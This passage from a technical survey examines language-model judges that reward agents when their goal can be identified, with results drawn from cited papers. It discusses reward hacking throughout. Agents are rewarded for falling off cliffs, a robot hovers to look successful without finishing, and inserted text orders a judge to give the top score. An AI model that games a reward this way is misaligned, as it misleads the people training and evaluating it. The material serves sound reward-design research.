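Lubana and colleagues report that the true instruction scored highest in every task, but their results include exceptions. In the second task, changing the objects made no difference under any of the three objectives, perhaps because the change often left the text as it was. In the rotation task, the altered instruction scored slightly higher than the true one under two of the objectives. The averages also don't show how often the true instruction ranked first for individual trajectories. Lubana and colleagues applied no prior correction. They also trained no policy, so they tested the reward only on behaviour they had chosen in advance.

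### The probability of "True" as a reward

In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) tried both instruction likelihood and a yes-or-no question with modern video-language models. Their main method shows the model a video of a robot, states that the robot completes a given task, and asks whether this is true. The reward is the log-probability of "True". They chose this word because its probability differed most between successful and failed attempts.

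Scoring the whole instruction worked less well, although Chen and colleagues give no figures. They attribute this to the model assigning a higher probability to an object's name as soon as the object appears in the video. If the instruction is to peel an apple, the word "apple" scores well even if the robot never touches the apple. Subtracting a score based on the first frame might remove much of this effect, but the version they tried did not do this.

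The yes-or-no reward tracked progress closely. With Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, the rank correlation between the reward and the order of the frames was 0.942 on 497 successful attempts at 113 real-world tasks. When the same model wrote progress scores for shuffled frames, the correlation was only 0.316. Robometer, a reward model trained for robotics, reached 0.858. A high correlation doesn't show that the model used the instruction, since any score that always rose with time would get a 1.

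Chen and colleagues therefore also scored the final video of each of 20 tasks under all 20 instructions. They rescaled the resulting matrix so that every row and column summed to 1, then averaged the values for the 20 matching video-instruction pairs, which would give 0.05 by chance.

| Model | Average share for the matching instruction |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.420 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.376 |
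| Robometer-4B | 0.149 |

Each row of this matrix resembles a goal-identification question with 20 options, but the rescaling also uses the fact that each instruction belongs to one video. A judge reading a single attempt doesn't know this, so the 0.420 is not an estimate of q(g*).

In another test, the average log-probability of "True" was −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with an instruction from another task. The right instruction made "True" about 29 times as probable, but −1.68 corresponds to a probability of only 0.19. The difference between instructions is more informative than the probability alone. However, instructions from other tasks are easier to reject than nearly correct instructions for the same scene.

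The method is sensitive to the prompt's format. Adding the markers that normally separate the turns of a conversation reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's rank correlation from 0.945 to 0.500 on three of the robot datasets. Google's interface for Gemini 2.5 Pro imposes such a format, which may be why the method did worse than written progress scores with that model. A trainer who uses a company's model may be unable to avoid this problem.

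Chen and colleagues also used the reward to train a robot arm by imitation. They collected 50 demonstrations for each of six tasks and gave more weight to the steps that raised the reward most. The average score over ten trials per task was 6.8, compared with 4.8 for ordinary imitation of the same demonstrations. Because the demonstrations were fixed, the robot could not discover, by trial and error, behaviour that the judge overrated.

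Asking whether each instruction was completed can also leave two instructions tied. A robot that washes the red mug and leaves it in the sink has completed both "wash the red mug" and "put the red mug in the sink". Two confident "True" answers give each instruction a q(g) of about 0.5, whereas a multiple-choice judge could favor "wash the red mug" because only that instruction explains the washing.

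### Multiple choice against separate scores

The most extensive early comparison is by Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*. They tested Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, on 20 datasets of questions, using two methods. Multiple choice listed the options with letters, while separate scoring scored each answer's text on its own. Multiple choice was more accurate by an average of 8.3 percentage points without solved examples, 12.2 with one and 9.7 with several. Its true advantage may be larger, because they compared it with whichever version of separate scoring did best on each dataset's test questions.

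The advantage depended on the model. In the next table, "separate" is the best result among the uncorrected, length-corrected and prior-corrected scores, all with five solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | OpenBookQA, separate | OpenBookQA, multiple choice | StoryCloze, separate | StoryCloze, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 57.4% | 41.4% | 76.4% | 70.8% |
| InstructGPT | 58.4% | 77.4% | 82.4% | 97.6% |
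| Codex | 65.6% | 83.0% | 84.0% | 97.4% |

InstructGPT and Codex are versions of GPT-3 with further training. Robinson and colleagues attribute the two models' improvement to a better ability to connect letters with answers. They measured this ability by presenting the options in every order and counting how often a model chose its most common answer. GPT-3 was much less consistent than the other two. A trainer whose judge often changes its answer when the options are reordered should therefore consider scoring the instructions separately.

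Multiple choice was also less affected by oddly written text. Randomly changing the case of letters reduced accuracy by 12.4 points on average with separate scores, but by 1.3 points with multiple choice. Adding random spaces reduced it by 10.3 and 0.5 points respectively. A judge choosing between options can usually work out what a misspelt instruction means, while a text score falls with every unlikely token.

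Separate scoring did better on four datasets. Three of them tend to have short answers, which can vary less in length and wording. The instructions in the mug example are also short, but some use more common wording than others.

Newer models show an even larger split between types of question. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, tested 22 open models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families without solved examples:

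| Questions | Multiple choice | Separate scores, averaged per token |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| MMLU | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| HellaSwag | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA (practical tasks) | 60.3% | 78.0% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that multiple choice suits questions that require an explicit comparison, while separate scoring suits texts that need a natural ending. Providing up to ten solved examples reduced the difference between the two methods but usually didn't eliminate it. The study didn't use prior correction, which might have narrowed the difference on MMLU and ARC-Challenge. The type of question doesn't fully explain the results, because StoryCloze asks for a story's ending, yet both InstructGPT and Codex did far better on it with multiple choice.

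Choosing the instruction that best explains a record looks more like an explicit comparison. A record of putting a mug in the sink may differ from a record of washing it by only one line about a tap, and a model that sees both instructions can look for that line. If it scores the instructions separately, it has to judge each one without knowing which detail will matter. But none of these datasets contains records of an agent's behaviour, so they provide only indirect evidence about goals.

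### Asking about goals against scoring actions

*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) directly compares the two methods on questions about goals. Its test uses 134 videos of a simulated person looking for objects in an apartment, along with text describing the rooms and the person's actions. Half of the 600 questions concern the person's goal, and each has two options. For example, if a woman passes a wine glass without taking it and heads for a microwave with a cupcake inside, she is more likely to be looking for the cupcake than the glass.

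Jin and colleagues put some of these questions directly to language and vision-language models. They also built a method called BIP-ALM, which works in four steps:

1. Software converts the video and text into a list of facts and actions, such as "the apple is in the fridge".
2. GPT-4 turns each answer into a possible goal and a belief about where the object is.
3. A smaller language model estimates the probability of each action, given that goal and belief.
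4. The program multiplies the probabilities and picks the answer that makes the whole sequence more likely.

The belief matters because a person may open an empty cupboard expecting to find a glass there. A robot with a limited view of the room can behave the same way. The table gives accuracy on the goal questions, where guessing would score 50%. It also includes later results from Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*.

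| Method | Text only | Text and video |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 or GPT-4V, direct question | 34.0% | 34.7% |
| o3-mini, direct question | 46.8% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1, direct question | 51.4% | Not tested |
| BIP-ALM with GPT-J | 61.7% | 69.0% |
| BIP-ALM with Llama 2 7B | 58.7% | 73.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues' method with Llama 3.1 405B | 72.9% | 76.9% |
| People | 74.0% | 88.5% |

GPT-4V's score is below chance because of a systematic mistake. In one type of question, a person opens a container, sees what is inside and closes it without taking anything. GPT-4V answered 4% of these correctly. Jin and colleagues suggest that it treated something in the container as the goal. If its answers were used as a reward, this mistake would penalise a robot that rightly left a cupcake behind while looking for a glass, and reward one that should have taken the cupcake but didn't.

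The comparison favours scoring actions in one respect, because Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the small models in BIP-ALM on 1,000 simulated videos from the same kind of apartment, while GPT-4 and GPT-4V had no such training. They report that their method beat GPT-4 even without fine-tuning. But Bayes' rule doesn't help if the model misjudges what someone with a given goal would do, and Zhang and colleagues' later results show how much the training matters. With action probabilities from Llama 3.1 models that hadn't been fine-tuned, accuracy on goal questions was 51.3% at 8 billion parameters, 56.3% at 70 billion and 60.0% at 405 billion, apparently with video as well as text. On the container questions, even the largest model scored only 21.3%.

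Zhang and colleagues used the largest model without fine-tuning it. They fine-tuned a small model instead, then multiplied the large model's probability for each action by the ratio of the small model's probability after tuning to its probability before. If fine-tuning doubles the small model's probability for closing the container, the large model's probability also doubles before rescaling. This raised accuracy on the container questions to about 76%. A trainer could do the same with a robot's records, given enough good examples to fine-tune the small model.

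The models that answered directly are now old, and newer ones may do much better. The experiments show that a model can answer a direct question about a goal incorrectly while action probabilities from a much smaller, fine-tuned model give the right answer. They don't show that scoring actions is better when both methods use the same model with the same training.

Another practical drawback of scoring actions is that small errors accumulate over a long record. If a model overestimates each action's probability under the wrong instruction by 5%, that instruction's odds rise by a factor of nearly six over 36 actions, the average in the MMToM-QA videos. The actions also need meaningful descriptions, because language models are poor at interpreting robot movements written as numbers. *MuMA-ToM* (2024) criticised BIP-ALM for its hand-designed symbols and need for fine-tuning, and proposed a related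 method that describes situations and actions in ordinary language and needs no fine-tuning.

### Choosing a method

The costs in this table are for eight attempts and four candidate instructions.

| | Multiple choice | Instruction text | Actions and Bayes' rule | Yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Usually best on general questions with capable models | Depends heavily on the type of question | Best on MMToM-QA with fine-tuning, much weaker without | Good at detecting success, little tested on near misses |
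| Effect of option order | Can be large | None | None | None |
| Effect of wording | Small | Large, but prior correction helps | Small for the instruction, larger for the action descriptions | No competition between wordings, but sensitive to prompt format |
| Model passes | 8, or 32 with every rotation | 32, plus 4 for the prior | 32 | 32 |
| Access to probabilities | Answer letters, or none with sampling | Every token of the instruction | Every token of the actions | "True" and "False", or none with sampling |
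| Reasoning before the answer | Easy | Difficult | Difficult | Easy |
| Reward at every step | One more call per step | Four more passes per step | Included | Four more calls per step |

The number of passes overstates some of the differences in computation. When the record comes first in the prompt, a program can store the model's processing of it and reuse the result for every instruction. Scoring instruction texts or asking yes-or-no questions then takes little more computation than reading the record once. Scoring actions doesn't allow this, because the instruction has to come before the record.

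Multiple choice is the best starting point when the judge is a capable model and the alternatives differ in small details. The judge can compare the instructions directly and reason before answering, and the method works with models that return only text. Its main weakness is that option order can affect the judge's answer, but a program can measure and reduce this effect with PriDe or rotation.

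Yes-or-no questions are better when many attempts fit none of the instructions, or when one instruction contains another. If a robot told to "bring a mug" brings the red one, "bring a mug" and "bring the red mug" can both get a high probability of "True". The program should then use u(g*) directly as the reward, because normalising would bring back the incentive to choose the blue mug. The red mug would earn about 0.5 and the blue one nearly 1.

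Scoring actions suits agents whose records consist of named actions, such as clicks or calls to software tools, especially if the trainer has good examples for fine-tuning and wants a reward at every step. Scoring instruction text is the least attractive choice for most agents, but it can still be useful with an open model that is bad at answering with letters, as long as the program subtracts a score based on the starting scene.

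A trainer can compare the methods on the 100 or so labelled trajectories collected to test the judge before training. Only the trajectories on which two methods disagree help to decide between them. If exactly one of the two is right on each of 20 trajectories, a split of 15 to 5 is reasonable evidence that the method with 15 is better, while a split of 14 to 6 could easily be chance.

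## What happened when models were trained on similar rewards?

Nobody appears to have published a training run that uses goal identification itself as the reward, though one could exist under another name, for example in research on image prompts, personas or legible robot motion. The evidence on training therefore has to come from similar rewards.

Some recent work uses part of this design. *Can Jev be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities for fixed options, in reinforcement learning, but to choose actions or estimate how good they are. *UpSkill* (2026) applies skill discovery to language models, so the responses have to reveal a skill number rather than an instruction. Guo and colleagues used alternative goals to train an agent, but no judge had to identify the goals. Five other projects are more informative. Four rewarded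 agents or language models for matching their instructions, and one used a judge to score individual actions.

### LEARN: a classifier for matching instructions

In *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) built a network called LEARN for the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. They cut recordings of human play into 2,708 three-second clips and paid people to describe each clip as an instruction, such as "Jump over the skull while going to the left".

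LEARN takes as input an instruction and the share of time spent on each action, such as 40% jumping and 35% moving left. It receives no images of the screen. Goyal and colleagues made matching pairs by combining a clip's action shares with its own instruction. For mismatched pairs, they used another clip's instruction or generated random action shares. The network learned to distinguish matching from mismatched pairs.

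During reinforcement learning, LEARN estimates the probability that the agent's actions so far are related to its instruction. Subtracting the probability that they are unrelated gives a score φ, and the agent gets a bonus at each step:

bonus at step t = γφₜ − φₜ₋₁

γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a rise in φ from 0.2 to 0.6 earns 0.394, and a fall back to 0.2 costs 0.402. The agent therefore can't profit by repeatedly raising and lowering its score. Goyal and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal for the game's own reward is still optimal with the bonus.

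They trained agents on 15 tasks, each with a game reward of 1 for reaching a certain place. After 500,000 steps, agents with the bonus had completed their task 1,529 times on average, compared with 903 times without it. That is 69% more, although the paper reports 60%. Agents with the bonus learned significantly faster on 11 tasks and slower on one.

Unlike goal identification, LEARN classifies one pair at a time, so the alternative instructions appear only in its training data. It can't distinguish "rinse the mug, then dry it" from the reverse, because both orders use each action in the same proportion. Since the game's reward remained in place, the bonus only had to speed up learning.

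### CLIP as the judge

The closest published match is by Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*. They used CLIP, the model that matches images to text, to compare the agent's current view with its goal and with a set of other goals. CLIP turns the image o into a vector f(o) and each goal g into a vector e(g). A softmax over their similarities gives the probability of the true goal:

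q(g*) = exp(f(o)·e(g*) / T) / Σ exp(f(o)·e(g) / T)

The agent then gets the threshold reward described earlier: 1 if q(g*) is high enough, and 0 otherwise.

The temperature T controls how much a difference in similarity affects q(g*). If the true goal has a similarity of 0.30 and three alternatives have 0.25 each, q(g*) is 0.98 with T = 0.01 but only 0.48 with T = 0.05. With 50 such alternatives instead of three, q(g*) at T = 0.01 falls to 0.75. A designer therefore has to choose the temperature, the threshold and the number of alternatives together.

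Baumli and colleagues drew the alternatives at random from goals achievable in the environment, and kept them fixed throughout training so that the reward wouldn't vary by chance. They left alternatives written by a language model to future work. Each agent started from random behaviour and learned only from the CLIP reward. They used the simulator's own success check only to evaluate the result.

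One environment was Playhouse, a simulated home in which the agent had to find an object, lift it, or place it near another. The other was an emulated Android phone, where the agent had to open a particular app. One set of phone tasks used ten common apps, and a larger set added 50 less familiar ones. In both environments, actual success on goals held out from training rose along with the CLIP reward. The CLIP reward made systematic errors, but Baumli and colleagues saw no reward hacking within their training budget, meaning actual success never fell while the CLIP reward kept rising.

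The design may have helped. An episode ended as soon as the agent got the reward, so the agent couldn't collect it repeatedly. An open app also fills the screen, which leaves the agent few ways to produce a misleading image. Neither condition would hold for a judge that reads a long record of a robot's work. Even with this design, the agent might still have found a weakness if it had trained for longer.

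Baumli and colleagues compared CLIP models with 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters on a fixed set of Playhouse trajectories. Larger models identified successes more accurately, and agents trained with them did better on the held-out tasks.

The wording of the task description also mattered. On the phone tasks, "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android" produced better agents than "Open [TASK]". Baumli and colleagues suggest that this is because CLIP learned from image captions, which usually describe what an image shows rather than an action that led to it. A generative judge should depend less on the wording, since it can infer the state an instruction would lead to.

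CLIP scores each goal separately, so it has no position or label bias. But it uses only the current view instead of the whole trajectory, and it can't reason about the evidence first.

### False positives

In other environments, a reward based on CLIP made agents perform worse. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested two reward models that score how similar an agent's behaviour is to an instruction. Pixl2R uses only the current frame, and ELLM− uses what changed during the trajectory. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned both on expert play and added their scores to a reward for reaching the final goal. Agents did worse with either model than with the goal reward alone in all three environments: Montezuma's Revenge, the survival game Crafter, and a Minigrid task of visiting places in a set order.

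The models often rewarded behaviour that didn't carry out the instruction. Huang and colleagues took matching pairs of trajectories and instructions and reversed the trajectory, negated the instruction, swapped the order of two tasks or removed one of them, and the scores stayed high. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents earned rewards for falling off cliffs.

Huang and colleagues argue that these false positives do more harm than false negatives, in which correct behaviour goes unrewarded. Suppose an agent has to pick up a tool and then fix a machine. If the model fails to reward picking up the tool, the agent can still learn from the goal reward. But if the model rewards the repair when the agent has only picked up the tool, it overstates how close the agent is to finishing. With a discount factor of 0.9, a state two steps from the goal is worth 0.81, and a state ten steps away is worth 0.35.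 An agent that is ten steps away because it has to go back and do the repair gets a reward suited to being two steps away.

One experiment compared two kinds of artificial reward error. The first version removed the reward from x% of the places where the agent should have received it, and the second added a reward of 0.1 at x% of the locations on the map. The added rewards harmed learning more, but the two versions didn't contain the same amount of error. If a map has 1,000 locations, ten of which should earn a reward of 1, and x is 20, the first version removes rewards worth 2 and the second adds rewards worth 20.

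The argument also depends on having a separate goal reward. If the judge's answer is the only reward and the judge never recognises washing, the robot has no other way to learn to wash the mug. False negatives could then be as harmful as false positives.

Huang and colleagues' remedy, BiMI (binary mutual information), first sets a threshold using trajectories that correctly carry out their instructions, so that most of them pass. It then pays a reward only once per instruction, and reduces it if the model often finds that instruction fulfilled:

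reward = max(1 − p(instruction), 0) if the score passes the threshold, otherwise 0

p(instruction) is the share of steps in the previous policy's trajectories at which the score passed. If the model finds "climb the ladder" fulfilled 70% of the time, whatever the agent is doing, the reward for it is only 0.30. For an instruction found fulfilled 2% of the time, the reward is 0.98.

This resembles prior correction, but the prior comes from the agent's own behaviour, so an instruction also loses value when the agent carries it out often and correctly.

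In this table, "novelty" is DEIR, a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Higher scores are better.

| Added to the goal reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI, and novelty | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM− | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
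| ELLM− with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| ELLM− with BiMI, and novelty | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

On average, BiMI improved Pixl2R's results by 67% and ELLM−'s by 22%, but the original rewards had been harmful. Compared with novelty alone, adding the instruction reward clearly helped only in Montezuma's Revenge. It made almost no difference in Minigrid, and in Crafter every version did worse than the goal reward alone. BiMI's discount may not suit Crafter, a survival game in which the agent has to repeat some tasks often.

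*VLAW* (2026) also uses a strict threshold when training robots. Its judge, a fine-tuned vision-language model, counts an attempt as successful only if the probability of "yes" exceeds 0.8. On 40 hand-labelled attempts, this threshold produced far fewer false positives than accepting the judge's yes-or-no answer.

Comparing an instruction with a list of alternatives could prevent some false positives without a stricter threshold, but only if the list includes what the agent did. Huang and colleagues give the example of "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill", which may get nearly the same similarity score. If the agent takes the blue pill and the red-pill instruction scores 0.30 and the blue-pill instruction 0.31, both would pass a threshold of 0.25. A softmax over the two scores with T = 0.01 would give the red pill a probability of only 0.27.

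### Recovering an instruction from a response

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) rewarded language models for responses from which the instruction could be inferred. In its method, FLIP, a small model reads only the response and writes the instruction most likely to have produced it. The reward is the F1 word overlap between this guess and the true instruction, ignoring "a", "an" and "the".

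Word overlap is a crude measure. For "put the red mug in the sink", it would give these rewards:

| Inferred instruction | Reward |
|---|---|
| Place the red mug in the sink | 0.80 |
| Put the blue mug in the sink | 0.80 |
| Wash the red mug | 0.50 |

A harmless paraphrase and the wrong mug get the same reward, because each changes one word out of five.

Wang and colleagues tested FLIP on RewardBench2, where a model must pick the best of four responses, using 13 models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. They compared it with three ways of asking the same models to judge responses directly. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, and random guessing would score 25%.

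| Method | Staying on topic | Facts | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate each response | 19.5 | 16.4 | 12.2 | 21.2 | 17.3 |
| Rank all four | 27.3 | 19.5 | 18.0 | 19.1 | 21.0 |
| Compare pairs | 24.2 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 19.7 |
| FLIP | 59.6 | 27.9 | 23.3 | 27.2 | 34.5 |

The direct judgements scored below chance partly because ties and badly formatted answers counted as wrong. A model that rates four responses from 1 to 10 will often give two of them the same score, while scores based on word overlap rarely tie. FLIP's advantage also comes mostly from one category, detecting responses that had drifted off topic. Its average in the other three was 26.1%, barely above chance. With models of 12 to 32 billion parameters, FLIP's lead over the best direct method shrank from 13.5 points to about 3, and comparing pairs of responses worked better for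 mathematics (36.1% against 26.3%).

They also used FLIP as the reward for training a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, on 12,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. These are some of the results:

| Reward | Following instructions (IFEval) | Science (GPQA) | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.4 | 44.9 | 62.3 |
| Ratings by a 1.7B model | 78.0 | 42.9 | 63.5 |
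| FLIP with the same 1.7B model | 81.3 | 43.1 | 64.6 |
| Ratings by a 4B model | 78.2 | 44.6 | 64.1 |
| FLIP with the same 4B model | 78.6 | 46.4 | 64.9 |

None of the five tests used FLIP's reward, so the trained model did more than make its instructions easier to guess. But FLIP's average advantage over ratings was only about one point.

To test for reward hacking, Wang and colleagues inserted text into responses that should have lost. For the direct judges, they inserted an order to give the response the highest score or always choose it. For FLIP, they inserted a paraphrase of the true instruction. They didn't test exact copies because a simple program can detect them. FLIP's accuracy fell but remained the highest. The insertions were fixed, whereas a policy in training could keep trying different wordings until one worked.

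FLIP's evaluation left out two parts of RewardBench2. One has single-word answers, which reveal too little about the question. The other has unsafe requests, which a model should refuse. FLIP could reward a model for complying with these, because a compliant response makes the request easier to recover. Goal identification has the same problem. If someone tells a robot to put a metal mug in the microwave and it rightly does nothing, the judge has no evidence of the instruction.

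### Would a small model also be good at choosing from a list?

Wang and colleagues suggest that FLIP works because small models are better at generating text than at evaluating it. Training gives a model a lot of practice at writing plausible text, including questions and instructions, but that doesn't necessarily make it good at rating responses. They cite earlier research where even GPT-4 agreed with its own answers only 76% of the time when asked to check them, and smaller models were less consistent.

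Choosing from a list partly resembles both tasks. The judge still has to reason from behaviour back to an instruction and doesn't have to decide how good the behaviour was, but it also has to compare the options and name a letter. One of Wang and colleagues' experiments suggests that small models may struggle with the comparison. When four Qwen3 models inferred instructions and the program measured word overlap, average accuracy was 37.4%. It fell to 21.0% when the same models rated the similarity between the inferred and true instructions, and rose only to 31.8% when Qwen3-32B did the rating.

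The experiment doesn't settle the question, because rating similarity from 0 to 1 can produce ties that a choice between different instructions would avoid. But small models also showed severe position bias when they ranked the four responses, and the 8-billion-parameter models that chose goals from screen recordings made many mistakes. FLIP's success is therefore weak evidence that a small model would be a good multiple-choice judge.

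A trainer could combine the two methods: the small model writes an instruction freely, and a program picks the candidate with the greatest word overlap. If the model writes "place the red mug in the sink", the overlap is 0.80 with the true instruction, 0.60 with the blue-mug and cupboard instructions, and 0.50 with the washing instruction. If it writes "put the blue mug in the sink", the blue-mug instruction scores 1.00 and the true one 0.80, so the robot gets no reward, whereas FLIP would have given it 0.80. The combined method also doesn't depend on option letters or order, although candidates that share more common words could still have an advantage.

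For robots, this kind of reward would depend on how well instructions can be recovered from behaviour. Wang and colleagues found no response in their data that could have come from several different instructions, but a record of a robot's behaviour is usually less specific than a long piece of text and may fit more than one.

### Rewards for individual actions

The experiment by Liu and colleagues that had Jev score an agent's actions shows that a fixed judge can improve training at every step, although it did not identify goals. Jev knew the goal and answered a yes-or-no question about each action. Liu and colleagues added its scores to the usual advantage from task success:

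A = A(success) + 0.5 × (s − s̄)

where s is the action's score and s̄ is the average over all actions in the group of attempts. They didn't divide the scores by their standard deviation, so small differences between them had only a small effect. This avoids the problem GRPO has near the log K ceiling.

They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table gives success rates in per cent.

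| Question to Jev | What Jev saw | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward for success only) | | 72.8 | 56.8 |
| Will the task succeed? | Record up to the action | 79.0 | 67.7 |
| Did the action help? | Record up to the action | 78.3 | 66.6 |
| Will the task succeed? | Whole record | 69.3 | 68.3 |
| Did the action help? | Whole record | 82.9 | 71.4 |

The results in the first row come from another paper, so differences in training set-up may account for part of the gain. The other four rows are easier to compare, and they show that both the question and the amount of context affect the results. A 7-billion-parameter model also improved, from 77.6% to 83.8% in ALFWorld and from 66.1% to 73.6% in WebShop.

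One example shows why it helps the judge to see the whole attempt. The agent had to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet, but it first put the mug there cold. When Jev saw only the record up to each action, it gave this mistake 0.79 and the later step of opening the microwave 0.20. When it saw the whole record, it gave them 0.60 and 0.76. Jev completed only 42.9% of the ALFWorld tasks when it chose the actions itself, so a judge doesn't have to be good at a task to help another model learn it.

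Scoring every action cost between $22 and $30 per training run. At that price, a decision model could also be a practical judge of goals, though how the question is asked may matter. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), a review of early evidence on such models, reports that for one set of questions, asking Jev for a separate probability for each option and then rescaling the probabilities gave much better calibration than asking a single multiple-choice question.

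A judge of goals could also use the whole record to score each action. The program would remove one action at a time and measure how far log q(g*) fell. But this would reward actions that reveal the goal, while Liu and colleagues' best question rewards actions that help achieve it. All four mug instructions require driving to the table, so removing that action from the record would barely change q(g*), and the robot would get almost no credit for it.

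## Can an agent be recognised without completing its task?

An action, or a whole attempt, can reveal a goal without helping to achieve it. If the robot holds the red mug over the sink and then leaves with it, the judge may be as sure of the true instruction as if the mug were in the sink. A robot can also complete its task without the judge recognising the goal. If the tap is in the way, a competent robot swings it aside before lowering the mug, but the judge may take this for the start of washing and give the true instruction a low probability.

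The table gives illustrative values of q(g*) for the four combinations:

| | Completed | Not completed |
|---|---|---|
| Identified | Puts the red mug in the sink and leaves (0.90) | Holds the red mug over the sink, then leaves with it (0.90) |
| Not identified | Moves the tap aside, then puts the red mug in the sink (0.30) | Stays at the dock (0.25) |

If these four attempts form a group and the reward is the probability, subtracting the average reward of the other three attempts from each attempt's reward gives the finished and the hovering robot the same advantage, +0.42. The robot that moved the tap gets −0.38 and the idle one −0.45. Training would reinforce hovering and discourage the successful attempt to move the tap almost as strongly as it discourages doing nothing.

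Identification and completion usually occur together. In *The Mirror Agent Model*, Persiani and Hellström (2022) describe experiments on which parts of its plan a robot should report to an observer. On average, the most informative actions were those that directly achieved the goal. In the mug example, that action is lowering the mug into the sink. Training can still make hovering common, as in the earlier calibration example.

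### Legible behaviour

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, call a robot's motion predictable if it matches what someone who knows the goal would expect, and legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can infer it from the motion. Their experiments confirmed that the two properties can conflict. For example, if two cups stand side by side, a straight reach for the left one is predictable, but for most of the way it could also be a reach for the right one. A reach that swings out to the left is longer but reveals the goal sooner.

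*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a standard measure:

Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(g* | ξ₀→ₜ) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

Here ξ₀→ₜ is the path up to time t, and f(t) gives more weight to early moments. With four moments and invented probabilities, the two reaches compare as follows:

| | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
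| Weight | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | |
| Straight reach | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Curved reach | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

A judge that reads only the complete record gives both reaches a score of 1.00, so a single reward at the end doesn't favour the curved reach, but rewarding the robot for q(g*) at every step does.

Exaggeration helps only up to a point. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, limited how far their robot could depart from the motion people expected. In tests with novice users, legibility rose significantly within this limit, but motion beyond it confused them and made them less confident that they knew the robot's intent. A language-model judge imposes such a limit only if the probability it assigns to the correct goal falls when the motion becomes strange.

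The delay can also be long. In *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, a 2025 paper on planning for an observer who sees only part of a grid, the agent lost reward for every step at which the observer was unsure of its goal. The agent moved back and forth in view before taking a hidden route to a goal far from the visible cells, but signalled less and went quickly to the goal when it was near them.

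Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, measured the cost in reinforcement learning. They took an agent that had already learned several policies and changed how it valued each action:

Q_leg(π, s, a) = Q(π, s, a) + α log P(π | s, a)

Q is the reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s while pursuing policy π. P(π | s, a) is the probability an observer assigns to π after seeing the action, and α sets the weight of legibility. Apart from a constant, the added term is the log reward for goal identification, but it uses policies instead of instructions and a single action instead of a trajectory.

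The agent moved through simulated tunnels with obstacles and patches of four colours. It earned 1 for each step onto a cell of its own colour and nothing for the others. Hitting an obstacle cost 10 and ended the attempt. The observer had to work out which colour the agent was seeking, so guessing would give a legibility of 0.25. These are averages over 200 attempts, with rewards as a share of the maximum available:

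| α | Legibility | Reward from own colour | Same measure for other colours | Tunnels completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 96% |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 92% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 87% |

The agent became more recognisable mainly by avoiding the other colours. Most of the gain in legibility came by α = 1, where reward and completion had each fallen by four points. Raising α to 5 added only 0.03 to legibility and lowered completion by another eight points. In some layouts with a high α, the agent kept so far from the other colour that it never reached its own, even with no obstacle in the way.

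The observer in this experiment was a copy of the agent's own value estimates, and the agent didn't learn from the legibility term. The results therefore show what an agent can lose by being legible to a well-informed observer, but not what a policy would do after long training against a language model.

Legible motion can be worthwhile despite its drawbacks when people work beside the robot. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, found that predictable and legible motion improved performance in a physical task shared by a person and a robot, and raised people's ratings of trust and comfort. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites further studies in which legible motion made people feel safer. According to *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026), conveying a goal through actions matters most when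 the agent and observer have no other way to communicate. But the person who gave the instruction already knows the goal and is better served by predictable motion, and legibility has no benefit when nobody is watching, as when a robot tidies an empty kitchen.

### Words that name the instruction

An agent that can write can be recognised more easily by stating its instruction. Neither shuffling the options nor choosing closer alternatives prevents this.

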